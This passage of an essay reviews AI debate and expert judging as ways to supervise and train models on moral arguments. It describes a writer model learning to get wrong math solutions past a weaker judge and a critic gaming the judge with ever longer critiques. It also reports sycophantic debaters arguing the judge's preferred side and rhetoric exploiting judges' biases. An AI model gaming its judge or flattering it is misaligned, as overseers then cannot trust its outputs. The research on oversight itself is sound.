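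They were less confident about ethics. They asked whether argument can talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments, and they worried that a debate may rest on a premise that both agents accept and the judge doesn't. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the central claim holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check. The prime-number debate narrows to something the judge can verify. A debate about Ana could narrow to whether a promise binds in its own right, and the judge would then have only the intuitions that premise-by-premise scoring already relies on.

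### What judges learn from debates with known answers

In early tests with people, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help judges answer reading-comprehension questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results with three rounds. The debaters, the strongest of which ran on GPT-4-Turbo, had read a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't see, and each argued for one of two answers to a question about it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge questioned it.

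| Help the judge received | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent, but less accurate in consultancy. Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies in a similar way for political chats, where no opponent answered the model, and the model's claims became less accurate. Having an opponent therefore seems to change what training for persuasiveness rewards.

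However, software verified the debaters' quotations from the story, which gave judges a source of truth that moral debates lack. Later researchers removed this advantage by letting judges see everything the debaters saw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle and another agree or disagree with the solution. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge stopped approving wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and its presence made the judge do less checking of its own. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible. A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

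People still gain something from debates without hidden texts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic airliners, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate the question raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little better than chance. Consultancy left it at about 50%. Accuracy on related questions that the debate hadn't covered rose by eight points, but the increase was far from statistically significant. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse.

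All these experiments test finished models, whereas the proposal here is to train models on the outcome. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did that for mathematics at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a model replaces the human raters.) Without debate, a Gemini model wrote solutions and a weaker Gemini judged them, and the writer soon learned to get wrong solutions past the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the writer and critic were each rewarded with their share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the writer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

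Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers. After the peak, accuracy held up with debate but declined without it. This difference matters more than the gap at the peak, because a developer with no answer key, as in ethics, can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

But in early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they admit the limit also keeps the critic from making subtle points. They think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts it. So rebuttals can become sophistry, just as arguments can.

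### Arguments too long to rebut

A word limit doesn't help against an argument whose flaw nobody can find. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate counterintuitive physics questions and found what they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater argues for a false claim in many plausible steps. One step must be wrong, but even the dishonest debater doesn't know which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't point to the mistake. With 100 steps, a random guess finds it 1% of the time. The judge can't reject every long argument that withstands criticism, because some of them contain no mistake.

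Irving and colleagues' proof avoided the problem only by assuming players with enormous computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs much less computing power, even if its opponent uses far more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses obfuscation directly. One agent, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim.

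The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. It can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%, and if the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is only 37%. If the prover can't name a step that deserves a higher probability, the judge has no reason to be confident in its long argument. The guarantee holds only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion and the judge can settle the smallest claims correctly.

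The method could help with an argument about housing policy, which might contain a hundred factual steps. But Singer's argument for helping distant strangers has only three premises, and critics know which one they dispute. The disagreement is over how probable that premise is, and the prover and estimator could argue about that probability without reaching a smaller claim that the judge can check.

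### Debates without an answer key

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues, who ran an experiment on scientific topics a year later, asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, each question several times in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

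All four models won more often when defending the view they had given beforehand. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying, meaning arguing against one's own belief, is harder than refuting a lie. The result would also fit Mill's advice to hear each case from someone who believes it. But the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating. If the judge and the debaters had picked up similar moral views from similar training, a model defending its own view would usually be defending the judge's view too, and would win more often for that reason.

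A second model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched their author's view. It preferred the arguments that went against that view, rating them clearer and more relevant. Rewarding debate wins would therefore have pushed these models in the opposite direction from rewarding argument quality.

The models were also sycophantic. When the researchers told them the judge held the opposite view, they often chose to argue the judge's side. Irving and colleagues let agents choose their answers so that neither would have to lie. But on a moral question where the judge already has an opinion, both agents could choose the answer the judge likes, and neither would attack it.

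Outcomes also depend on the characters the debaters play. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models personas that combined age, gender, country, class, politics and personality, and had them discuss 131 relationship disputes from Reddit on which human readers had split. Politics and personality had the most influence on whom an agent blamed and on whether a pair reached agreement. Agents grew more confident during the debate whether or not they changed their minds, so their final confidence did not show that an argument had survived rebuttal. On a scale where 1 blames the storyteller and 5 blames the other party, GPT-4o averaged 2.7 as an outsider, 3.3 when playing the storyteller and 1.8 when playing the other party. However, personas are a model's idea of how such people argue, and real people might differ less predictably.

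Some models can argue well and still be unreliable judges. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model. Professional annotators and four other models scored each argument and then named a winner. The annotators chose the side with the higher total score 73% of the time, and the models did so 55% of the time. The sample was small, the models were from an older generation, and the annotators often disagreed about who had won. But stronger models are inconsistent too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where the answers were of similar quality. Asking a judge to write its own criteria first reduced the inconsistency. The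 questions in this study were general, and people were also inconsistent on the difficult ones.

### Weak critics and persuasive critics

If a developer trained a model on survival scores anyway, an argument could score well just because its critics were poor. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but that requires knowing the right answers. A developer working on ethics could instead plant flaws, for example by deleting "nobody has released her" from the plain argument, and see whether the critic notices. The developer could then estimate how many unsound arguments survive, at least for flaws they know how to plant. This wouldn't reveal a blind spot the developer and critic share, and shared blind spots are a particular danger when one model is both writer and critic.

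Strong critics cause a different problem, because their rebuttals can do damage through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. When one side used a rhetorical style designed to exploit a bias in human judgment, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The study included only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one model judge, so rhetoric chosen at random would probably have a smaller effect. However, a critic in training would search for whatever works, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did.

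The survival score is especially vulnerable to appealing but unsound rebuttals because it uses the most damaging one. Picking the most damaging of 100 rebuttals can favour appeal just as picking the best-rated of 100 arguments can, so a clever but empty objection could give a sound argument a low score. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, an extra round of debate made up for it, so letting the writer reply should help, although the reply can be empty too.

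### Unpopular conclusions

Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He argued that the acts harmed nobody and that the usual reasons for punishing them were prejudice, but he never published the essay. Most people in Britain would now call his argument good. Raters of his own day would have scored it near zero and found almost any rebuttal convincing, because they rejected its conclusion.

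A developer might try to correct for this by scoring how far the rating drops, not the level it drops to. Bentham's essay might then fall only from 5 to 3. But an argument that the moon is made of cheese, and that we therefore ought to eat it, would also drop little because it would start near zero. A better correction is to ask raters whether the rebuttal identified a false premise or a gap in the inference, and to ignore whether they still accept the conclusion. Raters who dislike the conclusion will find such faults more easily, so this reduces the bias without removing it. Trained judges, such as philosophers, might separate the two questions better than most people.

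Debate might still do more for unpopular conclusions than a plain rating does, because judges hear from a critic of the popular view. Carro and colleagues' human judges corrected some mistaken beliefs about technology. But few people care what American policy on supersonic aircraft was, and it is harder to give up a moral belief that one's friends and family share.

### Stalemates between moral theories

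In the footbridge case, a utilitarian argues for pushing the man because it would save five people. A Kantian argues against it because pushing him uses him merely as a means. Each argument denies a premise of the other, so in Dung's terms they attack each other. Dung's cautious rule accepts neither argument. A more permissive rule allows two coherent positions, one containing each argument, but provides no way to choose between them.

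A survival score would have to quantify this, and the numbers would come from the judges. If most judges favour the Kantian argument, the utilitarian one loses nearly every debate, and a model trained on the results learns which theory its judges prefer. One alternative is to stop rewarding models for winning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two sides work together to reduce their dispute to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, and it reports an average gain of 12.9% in judges' accuracy. In the footbridge case, both sides would arrive at the question of whether it matters how a death comes about if fewer people die. Identifying that question is useful, but no judge can verify the answer to it.

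Opposing moral theories can support the same conclusion even when neither can defeat the other. A utilitarian can say that Ana should drive Ben home because being stranded would hurt him more than missing a concert would hurt her, and a Kantian can say that she should because she promised. They reject each other's reasons but agree that she should drive him. A developer could reward arguments whose conclusions hold on every position that critics have failed to defeat, which would at least stop the model from favouring one theory.

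Where the theories disagree, the model would have to answer that the question is open. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully defends that answer, but they warn that debate becomes useless if admitting ignorance is always the best move. That risk is greater in ethics, because a critic can nearly always find some theory under which an argument fails.

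## Philosophers as judges of moral arguments

A developer who doesn't trust ordinary raters to notice a doubtful premise, or to judge an argument fairly when they dislike its conclusion, could hire philosophers instead. Philosophers are trained to assess arguments, and one who has marked many essays on promising should notice that a promise can lapse for reasons other than threats. But they would help much less if irrelevant details swayed their moral judgments as easily as other people's. Several researchers have tested whether this happens.

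### The same cases in a different order

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Participants read pairs of moral cases and rated what someone did in each. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. In the Push case, a version of the footbridge dilemma, someone saves the five by pushing a man in front of the boxcar.

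People who read Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch just as harshly. People who read Switch first were more likely to accept it and then condemn Push. The order in which someone reads about two acts can't affect whether the acts are morally alike, yet it changed philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. The effect was no smaller among the 91 participants who had a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics.

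The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it after reading Switch first, compared with 46% after reading Push first. Endorsement was 70% when the order of two pairs of cases favoured the doctrine both times, and 28% when it favoured rejecting the doctrine both times. Other participants' views of the doctrine didn't depend on the order, perhaps because many of them didn't connect it with the cases. Schwitzgebel thinks skill in philosophy is often skill at finding principles to justify a judgment one has already made.

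That would be a problem for premise ratings, because the doctrine is the kind of premise that a developer would want philosophers to assess. For a second experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. To give the philosophers the best chance of using their expertise, they asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering each question.

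They also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same choice described in terms of how many would die.

| What participants did | What the researchers changed | Philosophers | Other participants |
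|---|---|---|---|
| Rated Push and Switch alike (2012) | Switch first → Push first | 54% → 73% | 55% → 71% (academics) |
| Chose the gamble (2015) | "Saved" → "die" | 32% → 79% | 43% → 83% |
| Endorsed double effect (2012) | Switch first → Push first | 62% → 46% | No effect |
| Endorsed double effect (2015) | Switch first → Push or a similar case first | 59% → 62% | 51% → 58% |

Most of the philosophers chose the certain option in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version. A reward model would therefore learn to prefer one or the other depending on which version's answers it was trained on.

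Participants with the enforced delay took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, but the order of the cases affected them as much as it affected the others. Order and wording had no less influence on philosophers who already knew the cases, who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on these questions. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar cases alike when they saw them in one order and 56% when they saw them in the other. This gap was bigger than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

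More encouragingly, the last row of the table shows no detectable effect of case order on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine. The evidence that order changes their principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases.

The effect of wording might also have a rational explanation. Someone could read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option look better, and read "600 will die" as "at least 600", which makes it look worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect the second scenario as strongly as the first, but people's answers to the second shifted towards their answers to the first.

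### Defending the experts

Regina Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the 2012 results are hard to interpret. Most philosophers met these cases years ago and have taught them since, so she would expect them to report the opinion they already held, which the order of the questions couldn't change. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to work out his answer if someone asked him whether we must help distant strangers. So the philosophers whose answers did change may never have settled on a view of these cases, or may have known that their view wavered. Neither group needs to rely on such judgments when building a theory.

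Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, philosophers start from confident moral judgments and set aside hesitant or unstable ones. A philosopher could be as easily swayed as anyone when first reading a case and still know not to trust that first reaction.

The 2015 experiment weakens this defence, since philosophers who claimed stable opinions gave no more stable answers than the rest. Rini replies that people may be reluctant to describe their professional opinions as unstable, so a questionnaire may not pick out the right group. Both sides agree that the order didn't change everyone's answer. Rini estimates that it affected 42% of philosophers, the difference between 70% and 28%. That is a minimum, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* also defends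 the usual methods of ethics against sceptics who cite these experiments.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five ways of manipulating a question on ethicists and laypeople. One was the change from "saved" to "die" that the 2015 experiment had used. It had the largest effect and was the only manipulation that significantly affected the ethicists in separate analyses. In another scenario, participants judged whether a man should make a noise that would divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. The question described the result either as saving the five or as killing the fisherman, and this difference significantly affected only the laypeople. Across all five scenarios, the manipulations affected both groups. The effect on ethicists was somewhat smaller, but not significantly so.

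Horvath and Wiegmann say that ethicists had an advantage in the shark case. The evidence for this is weak, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. Horvath and Wiegmann also point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments which manipulations ethicists would resist, so a developer would have to test each one.

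### Spotting gaps and judging premises

All these experiments measured opinions about cases. Judging an argument also involves asking whether its conclusion follows, and philosophers may be much better at that than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which graduate students in philosophy were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. In other research, philosophers did better on short arithmetic problems where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong.

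A philosopher is therefore a good rater for the argument that Ana must drive Ben home because nobody threatened her. The gap in that argument is logical, so finding it takes no special moral insight. The experiments give less reason to expect that a philosopher can tell whether the prevention principle in Singer's argument for helping distant strangers is true. Someone who has just imagined a child drowning in a pond might rate the principle higher than someone who has just imagined giving away their savings.

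A developer can reduce the influence of order by showing each philosopher the cases in a different order, so that order adds noise instead of pushing every rating the same way. Varying the wording works similarly, but the average may not mean much. If 32% choose the gamble under one description and 79% under the other, the average of about 56% doesn't show which description led people to the better answer.

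The developer could also ask each philosopher the same question twice, weeks apart and after different cases, and keep only the judges whose answers stay the same. This would help with Rini's difficulty, since philosophers can't tell by introspection whether their own answers waver, but it wouldn't exclude judges who are consistently wrong.

### A contest for essays written by AI

In 2026, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore announced the first AI Philosophy Competition, which asks philosophers to judge AI writing. Entrants may submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. A model must write most of each essay, though people may guide it, and entrants must report how they produced each one. Entries are due 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

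The first twelve judges named for the competition include David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness; the ethicist Hilary Greaves; and Kenny Easwaran, who works on probability and decision-making. The three main prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entries with creative methods. Forethought Research, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, is paying for the competition.

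The methodology reports may be more useful than the ranking. If the winners had one model criticize another's drafts, for example, other people could try this on moral arguments and see whether philosophers rate the results higher. One reader of the announcement expects the winning methods to make up for weaknesses that AI companies will soon fix anyway.

If the organisers also publish each judge's scores separately, we could see how far expert philosophers agree about AI-written arguments. A developer would need to know that before training a model on their scores, because a reward model can learn little from judges who contradict one another.

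The contest can't show whether AI writes philosophy as well as people do, because no human essays compete and the judges know that a model wrote most of every entry. The comparison of GPT-4o with a newspaper ethicist tested that better, though its raters were not philosophers. The contest results also won't show what a model typically produces, because an entrant can generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three, and a philosopher who picks and steers the drafts contributes some of the skill.

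A prize would also be weak evidence that an essay's argument is sound. In an earlier contest for essays about automating wisdom and philosophy, nearly all written by people, one judge thought that many claims in the essay that won $6,000 didn't follow from the arguments before them. She still thought it deserved a top prize for its ideas. That is reasonable, since a flawed essay can teach readers more than a correct one. But training a model on such prizes would reward it for interesting arguments with gaps in them.

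After the results come out, the organisers could invite critics to look for errors in all the shortlisted essays. If the highest-scoring essays had as many false premises and invalid steps as the others, we would know that expert scores mostly measured something other than soundness.

### Few experts and many arguments

Training needs far more ratings than a contest. The reward models in OpenAI's overoptimization experiments each learned from up to 90,000 comparisons. If a philosopher took ten minutes to compare two moral arguments, that many comparisons would take 15,000 hours. If the 53 specialists who wrote the criteria for MoReBench shared the work, each would spend about seven weeks on it full time. They would have to repeat it whenever the developer retrained the reward model on the AI system's new arguments.

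Philosophers also get tired. Matthew Braham, who teaches ethics, compared his own marking of 49 short exam answers with a Claude model's. By his account, he tired quickly of the handwriting, marked neat scripts leniently and untidy ones harshly, and went through lenient and severe runs. He thought Claude had done better. Neat handwriting is a clear case of appeal, and it influenced a professional who was trying to be fair. But Claude marked against model answers from Braham's lectures, and no such answers exist for a new moral argument.

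MoReBench avoids much of this labour because its specialists wrote their criteria once and a model applies them to any number of answers. A developer could do the same with ratings of whole arguments, by training a model on a few thousand expert verdicts and testing it on new arguments. High agreement with the experts would show only that the model had learned to judge as they do. A model that perfectly copied the philosophers in the 2015 experiment would also choose the gamble when a question mentioned deaths and avoid it when the question mentioned people saved.

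Philosophers also disagree about ethics itself. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they differ about what it consists of. On double effect, the philosophers in the 2015 experiment split about 60 to 40. If each preferred the argument that fitted their own view, the Bradley–Terry formula would give arguments that assume the doctrine a reward about 0.4 higher than arguments that deny it. The model would learn to favour the majority's view, and hiring a different panel could teach it the opposite.

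A developer can limit this by asking philosophers narrower questions, such as whether an inference has a gap or whether informed opponents reject a premise. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about whether a premise is true can still agree that it is contested.

### Fluent prose outside a judge's field

In July 2026, Schwitzgebel argued that journals should reject papers written by AI. Philosophers debated his argument in the comments on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Schwitzgebel accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But he argues that readers have limited time, and limited ability to follow the details when a subject is "even a little" outside their own specialism, so knowing that a respected expert chose the words is evidence that the details are right.

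His argument implies that blinding has a cost, because it removes a clue that judges rely on when they can't check a passage themselves.

One commenter had Claude continue a half-written paper and couldn't tell whether a step they found hard to follow made sense. They had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human philosopher would be worth the effort. A judge who assumes the same of AI may accept a meaningless step, but without that assumption they may reject a difficult step that is sound. Schwitzgebel adds that it is easy to agree with a sentence that is only approximately right once it is on the page.

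Other commenters disagreed about whether anyone could check such work. Patrick Lin said that philosophers, unlike mathematicians, usually have no way to verify an answer, and he worried about people flooding a discussion with instant arguments. Braham replied that philosophers can check some things, such as whether two formulations of a principle are equivalent.

Experts' attention is scarce even in mathematics. Easwaran recounted a conversation with someone at OpenAI who reported using AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. By that person's estimate, several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. Mathematicians can at least use proof checkers to reject many bad papers before reading them. Philosophers faced with 1,000 moral arguments would have to read far more of them.

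Bradford Saad, a philosopher who judged the earlier essay contest, noticed the problem of specialism in his own judging. Many of the ideas in one winning essay were familiar to him from an online community's writings, and he suspected that he would otherwise have greatly overestimated the essay's originality.

Matching each argument to a specialist would help, but moral arguments often draw on several fields. An ethicist judging Singer and Lindauer's case for preventing blindness could assess the comparison between a stranger's child and one's own without questioning the $25 price. An expert on trachoma would also need to review the argument.
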